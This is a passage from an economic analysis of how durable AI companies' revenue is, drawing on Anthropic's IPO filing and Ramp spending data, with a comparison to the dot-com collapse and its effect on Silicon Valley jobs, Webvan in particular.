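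So far the application companies have kept little of that saving. The margins in ICONIQ's survey imply that direct costs will fall from 55 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025 to 47 cents in 2026. That is a drop of about 15%, while the price of a fixed level of model ability should fall by about 90% over the same year. Some direct costs are not model costs, but that can't explain most of the gap. Customers want the newest models, agents use models far more on each task, and rivals pass their savings on in lower prices. Unless one of these changes, I expect margins to keep rising slowly and the Shooting Stars, whose gross profit covers less than half of their payroll, to need investors for several more years.

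## How lasting AI companies' revenue is

A company can cover its payroll from this month's sales and still have to lay people off next year if its customers leave. The second of the three tests for a company's jobs is whether its revenue would survive if its customers' investors withdrew. Customers also leave for ordinary reasons, such as the end of a trial or a cheaper offer from a rival, and most AI companies haven't been selling long enough to know how many will.

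### Run rates and trials

A run rate is an especially uncertain projection for a product that has been on sale for six weeks. The AI startup Genspark reached a run rate of $10 million nine days after launch and $36 million after 45 days, according to Xu Shan's 2026 article for the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, *AI泡沫里的硅谷* ("Silicon Valley in the AI bubble"). A run rate of $36 million is about $100,000 a day, and even at that pace from the first day, Genspark would have brought in only about $4.4 million in 45 days. The projection proved too low, since the run rate was $250 million by the end of March 2026, but an investor couldn't have known that on day 45.

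Trials can inflate the figure too. Xu found that large companies increasingly give AI startups six-month trials, where they might once have signed three-year contracts. Bryan Liu, an investment director at the venture firm Alumni Ventures, told Xu that many of these companies buy AI because the chief executive's annual plan has to include some, and they haven't worked out whether it pays off. The startups then include the trials in the growth curves they show investors.

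Suppose a startup has ten customers, each paying $50,000 for a six-month trial, which gives it an annual run rate of $1 million. If only four renew at the same price, the run rate falls to $400,000. If the founder had raised money and hired based on the $1 million figure, the startup would have enough staff for a business more than twice its size.

Some customers do sign long contracts. Liu cites multinationals that closed their call centres and committed to voice agents from companies like ElevenLabs for six or seven years, though he thinks such cases are still rare. Contracts have also become larger, according to Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bill payments. Its October 2025 report *Are we in an AI bubble?* put the average AI contract at $39,000 in 2023 and $530,000 in 2025, and projected $1 million for 2026. A few very large deals can pull up this average, and a large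 contract can still be short, so Ramp's finding doesn't contradict Xu's.

### Contracts that customers can leave

About $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of the company's revenue comes without long-term commitments, and that contracts let customers reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice.

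Anthropic's accounts list its committed revenue as "remaining performance obligations". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains that this figure combines money customers have paid in advance with non-cancellable deals that Anthropic has not yet booked as revenue. It rose 28%, from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion in the November amendment, while quarterly revenue grew faster, by 47%, over roughly the same period. The $13.8 billion equals less than eleven weeks of sales at the third-quarter rate.

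By comparison, Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone at least $276.2 billion, 20 times as much, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

An analyst interviewed by Morningstar described the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", which seems fair. Electric utilities have lasting revenue without long contracts because households can't easily stop using electricity. Whether AI companies' revenue lasts depends largely on how easily their customers could use less AI.

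To get more commitment from customers, Anthropic offers businesses cheaper rates if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year deals with a minimum spend, according to Kahn. Customers have a good reason to refuse, because prices keep falling. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which covers August 2026, reports that the effective price of a million tokens (the small units of text that AI developers bill by) had fallen 41% since March, from $1.15 to $0.68.

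A customer that uses $1 million of AI a month at list prices could sign a two-year deal at a 20% discount and pay $800,000 a month. If list prices then fell by 41%, the same usage would cost $590,000 without a contract, and the customer would be overpaying by $210,000 a month. In *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester advises buyers to resist long-term contracts and says some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost.

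Falling prices also mean that a developer has to sell more tokens to keep the same revenue. After a 41% fall, customers must use 69% more. So far they have, but Ramp points out that much of the extra volume is on cheaper models, and that some businesses now set a cheaper model as the company-wide default.

Customers' budgets are another limit. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, written in the spring of 2026, mentions that Uber's chief technology officer said the company had already used up its AI budget for the year. Such spending raises a supplier's run rate, but multiplying a spring month's sales by 12 would be justified only if Uber increased its budget rather than rationing its engineers' AI use. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Anthropic is more exposed to a corporate backlash than its rivals because it depends more on business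 customers.

Anthropic would lose a smaller part of its revenue if it strictly enforced its own rules. Fried reported that 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts believe that much of this revenue comes from distillation, in which a rival developer asks a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own.

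### How many businesses buy, and how much

The most reassuring evidence in Anthropic's prospectus is its list of large customers. Franzen reported that more than 1,900 customers each paid at least $1 million over the 12 months to the end of September, and about 250 of them paid at least $10 million. The five largest, which account for about a quarter of revenue, paid around $1.7 billion each in the first nine months of the year. Together, the 1,900 must have paid at least $12.4 billion, or 35% of Anthropic's revenue for the year, and probably much more.

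A company with 1,900 such customers can lose a few dozen ordinary ones without much harm, but losing the biggest would hurt. If the top five halved their spending, Anthropic's quarterly revenue would fall by about $2.1 billion. That would wipe out most of its adjusted operating profit, which was about $2.6 billion in the third quarter, unless the company could save on the compute it no longer needed for them. Its position was once worse, when Cursor alone accounted for 40–50% of its sales.

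AI adoption across the economy is rising from a low base. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 17% to 20% of American firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. That forecast appears to have been right, as WeWork's analysis of the same survey, reported in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*, put the figure at 21.7% in July.

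Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts AI use at about 37% among businesses with at least 250 employees. A Census Bureau working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that the 18% of firms using AI in at least one business function accounted for 32% of employment.

Ramp's figures are far higher. By its October 2026 update, 56.8% of the businesses on Ramp were paying for AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* attributes the gap to the bureau's method, especially an earlier question that asked only whether a firm used AI to produce goods and services. Ramp measures what companies pay for. The criticism of the old question is fair, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Ramp's customers chose a modern payments company and are probably more technical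 than most businesses. Both series are rising, and it is safer to rely on that trend than to choose between their levels.

AI companies' revenue depends much more on how much each customer spends than on how many customers there are. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found that the median firm spent $11.38 per employee a month on AI, about the price of one chatbot subscription. The top 10% spent $611, and the top 1% spent about $7,450. At that rate, a 100-person firm would pay around $8.9 million a year, as much as some 650 median firms of the same size. Ramp says the top 1% provides the vast majority of the model developers' business revenue.

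The top 1% is therefore the group to watch, and in August its spending per employee fell by 9.7%, from $7,976 to $7,205. The real fall may be smaller, because Ramp first estimated July's figure at about $7,400 and raised it when late transactions arrived. August's first estimate was only about 3% below July's first estimate. Many engineers also take holidays in August. But Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks that lower prices and the move to cheaper models also reduced spending, and those won't end with the summer.

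### Whether customers stay

Public retention figures for AI products are scarce and easy to misread. *Corporate spending on AI*, an undated blog post by Durner, discusses a Ramp report in which 82% of companies that had paid OpenAI a year earlier were still paying. Those customers also increased their spending by an average of 25% a month in their first year. That rate would compound to more than a fourteenfold increase over 12 months, which a typical customer surely didn't reach, so a few very fast growers probably dominate the average.

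Durner doubts the method, because companies tend to move from cards to invoices as their bills grow. If Ramp's data missed some of those invoices, a customer that was spending more could appear to have left, and the true retention rate would be higher than 82%.

A company can lose 18% of its customers in a year and still increase its revenue if the remaining customers spend more. If a seller has 100 customers paying $10 each, and 18 leave while the rest double their spending, revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,640. The risk is that this growth hides the departures until spending stops rising. With the same 18 departures and no increase in spending, revenue would fall to $820.

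Holmes reported in *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions* that the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI slipped from 42.5% in May 2025 to 42% in June, as more companies cancelled corporate chatbot subscriptions and looked for cheaper options. The share has since risen by almost 15 percentage points, though Ramp has also changed its method.

Model developers face a particular problem because their products age quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). This could reflect loyalty, since customers move to the next Anthropic model, but it also means that Anthropic has to win most of its revenue again every six months, against rivals that release new models just as often.

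Sources disagree about how hard it is for companies to switch AI suppliers. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value within six to 12 months, but that switching costs last because companies have built Claude Code into the systems that test and release their software. It puts Claude Code's share of corporate AI coding at 54%, but also counts this reliance on programmers as a risk. Ramp, however, found that the top 1% of spenders pay several AI suppliers at once. A company that already has accounts with OpenAI and Google can move work between them much faster than one starting from nothing, so switching costs for this group are probably lower than PitchBook suggests.

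### What buyers get for their money

Customers who earn more from AI than they spend on it will keep buying when money is tight. The best-known evidence that most customers don't earn that much is *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from a project at MIT. Xu repeats its main claim that companies had put $30 billion to $40 billion into generative AI and 95% of them had seen no return.

The method doesn't support so strong a claim. The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 publicly known projects, which is not a random sample. Out of every 100 organisations, about 60 had looked at a specialised AI tool, 20 had run a pilot and five had put one to successful use. So 80 of the 95 counted as failures never ran a pilot. Among the 20 that did, a quarter succeeded, which is not impressive but is well above 5%. General chatbots did better,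 with around 40% of organisations deploying one. The report also came out before companies started using coding agents on a large scale, so it is weak evidence about the customers who bring in most of the revenue now.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He is looking at the whole economy, where about a fifth of firms use AI and the typical firm spends almost nothing on it. Even large gains at a few thousand companies could be hard to see in national statistics.

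The more a customer spends on AI, the more productive AI has to make its employees to pay for itself. At the invented firm, an employee costs $20,000 a month. If that firm spent like Ramp's median, AI would have to make each person only 0.06% more productive, and nobody would bother to check whether it did. If it spent $7,205 per employee, the gain would have to be about 36%. Some software teams may well achieve that, but a manager cutting costs will certainly look at the bill. A company spending investors' money can put off asking whether AI is worth the expense for longer than one that has to show a profit.

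### Money that comes back to the investor

Janeway's example of circular financing is Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI, but Anthropic's prospectus makes its arrangement with Amazon easier to follow.

1. Amazon invests in Anthropic and receives a stake.
2. Anthropic promises to buy at least $110.0 billion of computing capacity from Amazon, and owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity.
3. Amazon delivers the capacity and Anthropic pays for it. Sean stresses that the cash moves only at this point, so Amazon can't bank the whole $110.0 billion now.
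4. Amazon also resells Anthropic's models to its own cloud customers and collects a fee.
5. Anthropic's sales grow, its valuation rises and Amazon records a gain on its stake.

Google and Microsoft are in the same position. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic owes all three for computing while they resell its models.

Whether this is harmfully circular depends on whose money Anthropic spends in step 3. If Amazon invested $10 billion and Anthropic, with no customers, spent it all with Amazon, Amazon's sales would rise by $10 billion without anyone outside the loop having bought anything. If Anthropic pays with money from its customers, it is making an ordinary purchase. At present it mostly pays with customers' money, since its operations bring in more cash than they use.

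That could change if sales fell. Anthropic would still owe the three companies $276.2 billion, and it would have to pay them from its cash reserves, which came largely from investors, including these three. Investors' money would then fund the loop when outside demand was weakest. OpenAI is already closer to that point, because it is burning investors' cash and buys much of its compute from Microsoft, which owns part of it.

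Circular financing mainly inflates the supplier's sales. Anthropic's purchases from Amazon make Amazon's cloud revenue look firmer than it is, but they don't add to Anthropic's revenue, which has to come from people who buy Claude. Circular financing therefore matters for a startup's jobs mainly if the startup funds its own customers. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has invested in other companies and promised some of them more money, but the filing describes the value of the investments as not material.

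Anthropic's sales through the three cloud companies' marketplaces aren't circular either, because most of the buyers are other businesses spending their own money.

### Customers who live on venture capital

Venture-backed customers are a bigger worry for most AI startups than circular financing, because one change in investors' mood can affect all those customers at once. For this reason, Liu judges an AI company by its customers. He told Xu that selling to other AI startups is riskier than meeting a need in a traditional industry, because the revenue depends on customers that are in a bubble themselves.

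When venture-backed customers cut their spending, an AI company's revenue falls by their share of its sales multiplied by the share of spending they cut. If they account for 60% of sales and halve their spending, revenue falls by 30%. Sales to other customers would then have to grow by 75% to replace the lost revenue, because they start from only 40% of the original total.

| Share of sales to venture-backed customers | Fall in revenue if they halve spending | Growth needed from all other customers to make up for it |
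|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 13% |
| 40% | 20% | 33% |
| 60% | 30% | 75% |
| 80% | 40% | 200% |

A fast-growing company might hardly notice at 20%, but at 60% the remaining customers would have to spend 75% more to make up for the loss, probably in the same year that their own budgets were under pressure.

The share of revenue that comes from investors' money is hard to estimate, because venture-backed customers can also spend money from their own sales. When Cursor had a gross margin of −23%, investors covered at least 19% of the cost of serving its customers. Without investors, Cursor would have had to cut its purchases of models by about a fifth or charge more, while a research startup with no sales would have had to stop buying altogether. Counting both simply as venture-backed ignores the costs that Cursor's customers covered. It also ignores that some of those customers were surely startups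 spending their own investors' money.

To judge accurately how lasting an AI company's revenue is, we would need to know what each customer pays, what share of the customer's costs its own sales cover, and the same information about that customer's main customers. A model developer could make a good start by matching its customer list against a database of funding rounds.

Some outside evidence comes from buyers' spending. Palazzolo reported in *New Data Show OpenAI's Viral Growth Among Startups. Can It Last?* that the accounting firm Kruze Consulting examined the expenses of more than 800 venture-backed startups in 2023 and found that the share using OpenAI's products had risen from 3% to 57% in ten months. These figures measure how quickly startups adopted AI, but not how much of OpenAI's revenue came from them. Ramp has announced a filter for buyers' funding background in its index, which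 covers more than 70,000 American businesses. The index is probably the best public tool for estimating startups' share of revenue, but it includes only firms that use Ramp, so any estimate would have to adjust for the large companies that don't.

Fortune 500 companies, Anthropic's safest customers, supplied at most about 29% of its revenue in the third quarter. Those that are customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic that quarter. The whole Fortune 500 takes in roughly $20 trillion a year, or $5 trillion a quarter, so even if all 500 companies had spent the full 0.1%, they would have paid Anthropic about $5 billion.

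At least 70% of Anthropic's sales must therefore come from other buyers. Individual subscribers and similar customers account for about 20%, which leaves half or more coming from businesses outside the Fortune 500 that pay by usage. Many of these businesses must be profitable, including large foreign companies, and others are startups that will need another funding round within two years.

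## What the dot-com collapse did to jobs

During the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, investors put huge sums into internet companies. Share prices peaked in March 2000, and about a year and a half later very little new money was going into funds for internet startups. Many startups that needed another funding round in 2001 couldn't get one. Jobs took longer to disappear, and many of the people who lost them worked for chipmakers and computer makers founded long before the boom.

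### From falling share prices to layoffs

The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, rose to about five times its starting level between 9 August 1995, when the early web browser maker Netscape first sold shares to the public, and 10 March 2000. Mann and Luo (2010), in *Crash and reboot*, reported that Silicon Valley took in about $65 billion of venture capital between 1995 and 2000, nearly a third of the national total. High-tech employers there added about 172,000 jobs in those years, or one for about every $380,000 of venture capital, though many of those employers must have grown without it.

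Startups often hired well before their sales justified it because founders and investors believed in a strategy called "Get Big Fast". In theory, the first company to win a market could keep it, so a startup had to sign up customers before its rivals did and could worry about profit later. The academic research behind this idea was more cautious, but the business press rarely mentioned the doubts, according to *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006).

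Until Christmas 1999, few people could check whether the strategy worked. A year earlier, reporters had judged online shops by their sales and customer numbers and not expected profits. In 1999 online sales doubled or trebled, but few of the shops made money. Goldfarb and colleagues think this news contributed to the fall in share prices. This table combines their figures with Mann and Luo's to show what fell and when.

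| Measure | Peak | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Internet companies going public, per quarter | 44 (third quarter of 1999) | 0 (fourth quarter of 2000) |
| New commitments to internet venture funds, per quarter | $15.1bn (fourth quarter of 1999) | $283m (third quarter of 2001) |
| Internet startups receiving venture capital, per quarter | 490 (first quarter of 2000) | about 50 (second quarter of 2002) |
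| Nasdaq index | 5,132 (March 2000) | 1,185 (September 2002) |
| Silicon Valley high-tech jobs, yearly average | 544,387 (2000) | 403,994 (2004) |

Using yearly data from the National Venture Capital Association, Mann and Luo also found that venture investment in Silicon Valley fell substantially from 2000 to 2003. It grew again afterwards but stayed far below its peak.

Investment continued after share prices peaked in March 2000. In the second and third quarters of that year, 27 venture-backed internet companies went public and venture firms raised $16.5 billion. A startup that raised enough money in March 2000 to last 18 months could pay its staff until September 2001. In Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley, unemployment was only 2.4% in December 2000, nine months after the peak, but it was 7.0% a year later.

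Mann and Luo place about 60% of Silicon Valley's high-tech job losses in 2002, which suggests a delay of about two years after share prices peaked. The real delay was probably shorter, because they compare yearly averages. If a company with 100 staff dismisses 20 of them on 1 July 2001, its average headcount is 90 for 2001 and 80 for 2002, so half of the cut appears in 2002 although nobody lost a job that year. Unemployment jumped during 2001, so the worst period for jobs probably ran from the middle of 2001 to the middle of 2002, about 15 to 27 months after the peak in share prices.

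Lack of funding was one of several causes of the job losses. The United States was in recession from March to November 2001. Many businesses had also bought new computers before 2000, fearing that old ones would mishandle the date, so they needed few more for some time. Foreign competition was growing too.

Goldfarb and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why venture capital dried up after the failures rather than shifting to smaller, more patient companies. In the model, venture capitalists learn early that big bets have failed and start choosing smaller ones. Outside investors hear about the failures later and can't tell a big bet from a small one. They also know that venture capitalists share in the gains but not the losses, which encourages them to take too much risk. After enough failures, the outside investors withdraw altogether, just when the venture capitalists are making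 better choices, and good startups lose their funding along with bad ones.

The three researchers concede that the institutions that invest in venture funds are better informed than the outsiders in their model, and they think the model better fits the people who bought newly listed shares. But venture capitalists depended on selling shares to those people, so the effect on startups would be much the same.

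### Webvan and the missing customers

Webvan, an online grocer, began delivering to paying members around San Francisco in June 1999. Five weeks later it placed a $1 billion order with the engineering firm Bechtel for warehouses in 26 markets, according to CNNfn's *Webvan in $1B expansion* (1999). Bechtel (1999) announced that Webvan had designed each automated warehouse to handle as much as about 20 supermarkets.

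Its only working warehouse, in Oakland, could process 8,000 orders a day. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, it was handling about 493 a day, or 6% of capacity, based on that summer's sales of $1.05 million a month. At that rate, the Bechtel order was worth about 80 years of revenue.

Webvan's Oakland warehouse later averaged 2,160 orders a day but needed about 3,000 to break even, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The average customer ordered less than twice every three months, and about half of those who tried the service didn't use it again. Even at two orders a quarter, 3,000 orders a day would take about 137,000 regular customers, so Webvan would have had to persuade some 270,000 people to try it. Filling the warehouse would have taken 364,000 regular customers. Webvan had 47,000 customers in 1999, according to the company profile *Webvan Group, Inc*.

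Investors funded the plan anyway. Webvan raised $375 million when it went public in November 1999, and its shares ended the first day worth $7.9 billion, compared with $18.3 billion for Kroger, the country's largest supermarket operator. The same week, a rival, HomeGrocer, raised $100 million from Amazon and others and said it would hire 7,000 people and open in 20 new places during 2000, according to The Seattle Times' *HomeGrocer Webvan a timeline* (2001).

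Less than a year later, Webvan and HomeGrocer merged because Wall Street would no longer fund two online grocers, according to The Seattle Times' *Webvan* (2001). When the merger closed in September 2000, the combined company had 4,879 employees, fewer than HomeGrocer alone had planned to add.

The figures in this table come from the company's results and from press reports on them. The losses for 2000 and 2001 leave out restructuring charges and pay in shares. The last two rows include HomeGrocer.

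| Period | Sales | Loss | Loss per dollar of sales | Staff soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $13.3m | $144.5m | $10.86 | – |
| Second quarter of 2000 | $28.3m | $57.1m | $2.02 | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2000 | $84.2m | $109.1m | $1.30 | 4,447 |
| First quarter of 2001 | $77.2m | $86.1m | $1.12 | about 3,500 |

On the same basis, and counting HomeGrocer for the whole year, Webvan lost $413.2 million in 2000, according to InternetNews' *Webvan Reroutes Business Model*. Losses were shrinking relative to sales, which gave its managers reason to say the business was improving, but sales fell by 8% in the first quarter of 2001. Some of Webvan's customers had worked at other dot-coms that also relied on investors' money to pay wages, and InternetNews' *Webvan Runs Out Of Gas* blamed part of its trouble on layoffs there.

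E-Commerce Times' *Webvan Pledges Cost-Cutting Measures* reported that Webvan had 640,000 active customers in early 2001 and an average order of $112. Fourth-quarter sales of $84.2 million equal about 750,000 orders at that average, or just over one per active customer.

Webvan's cash fell from $212 million to $115 million in the first quarter of 2001, about $32 million a month. At that rate, the remaining money would have run out around the middle of July. The company told investors that it needed only $25 million more to reach the second half of 2002, when it expected to stop burning cash, according to InternetNews' *Internet Grocer Seeks an Angel*. That plan depended on a steep fall in spending.

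In April 2001 Webvan left Atlanta and cut 885 jobs, about a quarter of its staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Webvan Slashes Work Force*. Its auditor expressed "substantial doubt" that it could survive the year. On 9 July, about a week before it would have run out of cash at its earlier rate of spending, Webvan closed and dismissed about 2,000 of its remaining 2,600 employees, CNNMoney (2001) reported. It had raised about $800 million, according to the Associated Press, and still had 750,000 active customers.

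Staff who had accepted part of their pay in shares had already lost much of that part. In March 2000 Webvan granted options to buy its shares later at a fixed price of $8.375 each. The shares ended that year at 47 cents, according to Webvan's *Form 10-K/A*, so the options were worthless unless the price rose about eighteenfold.

Parts of Webvan's business might have worked at a smaller size. Its warehouse in Fullerton, California, which still used HomeGrocer's system, was bringing in more cash than it spent by the end of March 2001. FreshDirect, a New York grocer, stayed at one site in Queens and refined its methods before expanding, according to strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble*. Webvan didn't have the money to do the same because it had spent it on warehouses it couldn't fill.

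Amazon shows that a falling share price alone didn't have to be fatal. *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* (Bezos, 2001) reports that its shares lost more than 80% in a year, but its sales rose from $1.64 billion in 1999 to $2.76 billion in 2000. Its operating loss fell from 26% of sales in the fourth quarter of 1999 to 6% in the fourth quarter of 2000. It also had $1.1 billion in cash because it had raised money early in 2000. If it had waited until the autumn to raise money, it might have had to make much deeper cuts.

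### Which Silicon Valley workers lost their jobs

Silicon Valley's high-tech industries lost about 140,400 jobs between 2000 and 2004, or 26% of their total, compared with 13% in the rest of the country. Mann and Luo break the losses down by industry.

| Silicon Valley industry | Jobs, 2000 | Jobs, 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet services, telecoms and data processing | 78,413 | 47,227 | −40% |
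| Computer systems design | 108,705 | 77,808 | −28% |
| Chips and other electronic components | 91,748 | 61,165 | −33% |
| Computer manufacturing | 58,328 | 38,315 | −34% |
| Communications equipment | 20,601 | 11,663 | −43% |
| Software publishers | 27,501 | 25,937 | −6% |

The internet group accounts for only 22% of the lost jobs, while the three kinds of hardware manufacturer in the table account for 42%. The manufacturers' customers included companies that were spending investors' money and ordinary businesses that cut back in the recession.

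Mann and Luo had to combine internet startups with telephone companies because the official categories changed, so these figures mix job losses from startups that were closing with losses from telecoms companies that were merging and cutting staff. The table also leaves out some of the best-known dot-com layoffs, including Webvan's, because Webvan was mostly a retailer and wasn't in any of the eleven industries they studied.

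*Employment in Silicon Valley high-tech businesses, 2000–2009* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2011) tracks Silicon Valley companies founded in 2000. Those in the internet group created 7,000 jobs that year, but fewer than 1,200 were left at surviving firms in 2009. Jobs at new computer systems design companies fell from 9,770 to 2,793. But employment in the computer systems design industry as a whole had recovered to within 9% of its 2000 level by 2008, as much of the work came back at other companies.

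Any group of new companies loses members over nine years, so the crash can't explain the whole fall. The jobs lost at internet companies founded in 2000 equal only about a fifth of the 31,186 jobs the internet group had lost by 2004. The rest were at older companies, including dot-coms founded between 1995 and 1999.

Yahoo was one of those older companies. In April 2001 it said it would lay off about 420 of its 3,510 employees, or 12%, because internet advertising was declining. It still made a profit of $7.6 million that quarter before one-time charges, according to CBS News' *Layoffs!*. Graham had worried in 1998 that startups were buying Yahoo's advertisements with venture capital, and this is the kind of loss he feared. Yahoo passed the third test for a company's jobs, since it could meet its payroll without new capital, but it had a problem with the second, whether its revenue would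 survive if its customers' investors withdrew.

Average pay in Silicon Valley's high-tech industries fell by 15.8% after inflation, from $120,064 in 2000 to $101,057 in 2004. Much of the drop may have come from smaller gains on stock options, which the figures count as wages, rather than from salary cuts. Average pay at computer manufacturers, for example, fell from about $223,000 to $126,000, which is hard to explain by salary cuts alone. In the internet group, average pay rose by 11.5% while jobs fell by 40%, perhaps because companies dismissed more of their lower-paid staff.

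The collapse also hurt employment outside technology. Silicon Valley lost 366,000 jobs of all kinds by 2004, about 1.6 outside high tech for each one inside it, though the recession would have eliminated some of them anyway. High-tech employment grew by only 7.9% over the next four years, and in 2008 it was still 20% below its peak. Profits recovered much faster, rising by 170% at the region's 150 largest companies between 2003 and 2004.

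### Nearly half of the dot-coms survived

In 2004, 48% of the 788 dot-coms that Goldfarb and colleagues studied were still operating, although companies like Webvan and eToys give the impression that almost every dot-com failed. The sample came from 1,142 business plans that founders had sent to a single venture capital fund between 1998 and 2002. Of these, 1,003 were for internet businesses. The researchers dropped 205 that never launched a website with something to sell, and another ten with incomplete records. They then searched for the companies online, using old copies of their websites to find out when each one had closed.

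A company counted as a survivor if it, or a company that had bought it, still offered the service in the original plan. This definition is generous because it includes 57 companies that others had acquired, and buyers can pick up a failing company cheaply. Including the 205 companies that never launched would lower the survival rate to about 38%. On the other hand, the rate could be too low, because the researchers counted a company as closed if its website hadn't changed for years, and they thought their sample probably contained more weak companies than average.

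Dot-coms closed at an average rate of about 14% a year. American carmakers closed at 15% a year between 1900 and 1909, and tyre makers at 30% in their worst year, 1921. New factories in established industries close less often, with about two-thirds lasting five years. The dot-com shakeout was therefore fairly ordinary for a new industry, at least in the share of companies that closed.

The share of companies that survived is a poor guide to the share of jobs that did, though. If 99 dot-coms had five employees each and one had 5,000, closing the large one and half of the small ones would leave half of the companies but eliminate about 95% of the jobs. Employment in the real sample was probably also concentrated in a few companies, since 59% of the companies reported no outside funding and most of those must have been small. Only 61 of the 376 survivors had one of the 100,000 most visited websites.

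Venture funding made no measurable difference to whether a company survived. Of the 138 companies that raised at least $3 million each, $2.92 billion in total, 69 had closed by 2004, the same proportion as in the rest of the sample. By contrast, Puri and Zarutskie, who studied all industries over 25 years, found that venture-backed firms are less likely to fail. Goldfarb and colleagues think the strategy that came with the money cancelled out its benefits. Investors may instead have shut companies that could have carried on as small businesses but would never have repaid them. In either case, employees of the well-funded dot-coms were no safer than those of companies that had raised nothing.

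The researchers even suspect that the boom produced too few internet companies. A founder who believed that the first big company would take the whole market had little reason to start a smaller one. When investors fled, founders with modest plans couldn't raise money either.

### What boom-time recruits earned later

Some people who joined technology companies during the boom earned less than their peers many years later, even if they were never laid off. *The Long-Term Consequences of the Tech Bubble on Skilled Workers' Earnings* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) used French payroll records to follow engineers, managers and other professionals who took their first full-time job between 1998 and 2001, aged 30 or under. It compared those who started in information and communication technology with similar people who started in other sectors.

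The share of these skilled beginners who went into technology rose from 17.5% before the boom to 31%, then fell back to 19%. Those who went into technology earned 5% more than their peers at first. That advantage was gone by 2003, and by 2015 they earned 6% less. Over the first 15 years they earned about 4% less in total, a difference of roughly €18,000.

Hombert and Matray found that people who joined the sector between 1994 and 1996, before anyone could have chosen it for the boom, also ended up 6% behind. This suggests that the gap did not arise because the boom drew in weaker recruits. People who joined between 2003 and 2005 started slightly behind their peers and then caught up, so technology had not simply become a bad sector to work in.

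Almost all of the gap came from smaller raises within jobs, and very little from people being laid off and taking worse jobs. Hombert and Matray think the recruits' skills went out of date quickly. Their evidence is that engineers fell behind while managers didn't, and that the gap was larger at firms that employed more engineers. They call this evidence suggestive, but it is consistent with Bai's finding that engineers and scientists who joined American startups in hot markets fell about nine months behind in their careers.

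In a later version of their paper, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*, Hombert and Matray (2026) found that money had gone disproportionately to the firms whose workers' productivity later fell the most. Young engineers who took investors' enthusiasm as a sign of a good employer would have been misled.

The records cover only wages paid by private employers in France, so they leave out anyone who moved to California, or who founded a company and paid themselves only in dividends. Some of the boom's biggest winners may be among these people. American startups also pay more in shares than French ones did, so the same study in the United States might find a wider spread of outcomes, with a few people doing extremely well.

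### How far AI companies resemble the dot-coms

The largest AI companies have far more revenue than Webvan had. Webvan ordered warehouses worth about 80 years of its sales at the time. Anthropic's compute commitments of $895.4 billion equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, and the payments run until 2045. Those commitments are still a large bet on future customers, but Anthropic has already shown there is demand at prices that cover most of its costs.

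OpenAI is closer to the dot-com pattern. Webvan burned $1.26 in cash for every dollar of sales in the first quarter of 2001, and OpenAI is burning about 89 cents. The main difference is that OpenAI's sales are growing quickly, while Webvan's had begun to fall.

AI startups also employ far fewer people for the money they raise. Webvan raised $800 million and had 4,879 employees, or about $164,000 for each, whereas Discovery Loop has raised $28 million for each of its 43. Webvan therefore had over a hundred times as many jobs to lose, though it had raised a third less money. Many of the jobs that depend on AI investment are at chipmakers, data-centre builders and energy companies, much as jobs at Silicon Valley hardware makers depended on spending by internet companies.

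The dot-coms' survival rate is a doubtful guide to how many AI application companies will survive. A small dot-com could cut its staff to two people and keep its website running for very little money. An AI application company still has to pay for the models it uses after layoffs. If it sells at a loss, as Cursor did until early 2026, it can't survive by shrinking unless it raises its prices or finds a cheaper model. Companies with healthy margins, such as those Bessemer calls Shooting Stars, have a better chance of surviving with a smaller staff.

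Investors may also take longer to react. Webvan went public five months after its first deliveries, so anyone could watch its shares fall from $24.88 to 47 cents in just over a year. Most AI startups are private, so their employees may not learn that investors have lost interest until the company fails to raise money.

Hombert and Matray's results probably apply best to engineers. AI tools and models change even faster than internet software did, and startups are again paying high wages to recruit technical staff. Someone who spends three years learning to work around the weaknesses of one generation of models may find that the next generation doesn't have them.

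## What the end of cheap money did to jobs, 2022–2023

Venture funding fell sharply again in 2022, and this time rising interest rates were a main cause. The US Federal Reserve's main interest rate averaged 0.51% from January 2009 to February 2022. By the end of 2023 it was 5.33%, according to the *Q4 2023 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2024), a quarterly report by a data company and the venture industry's trade association.

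### How low rates paid for hiring
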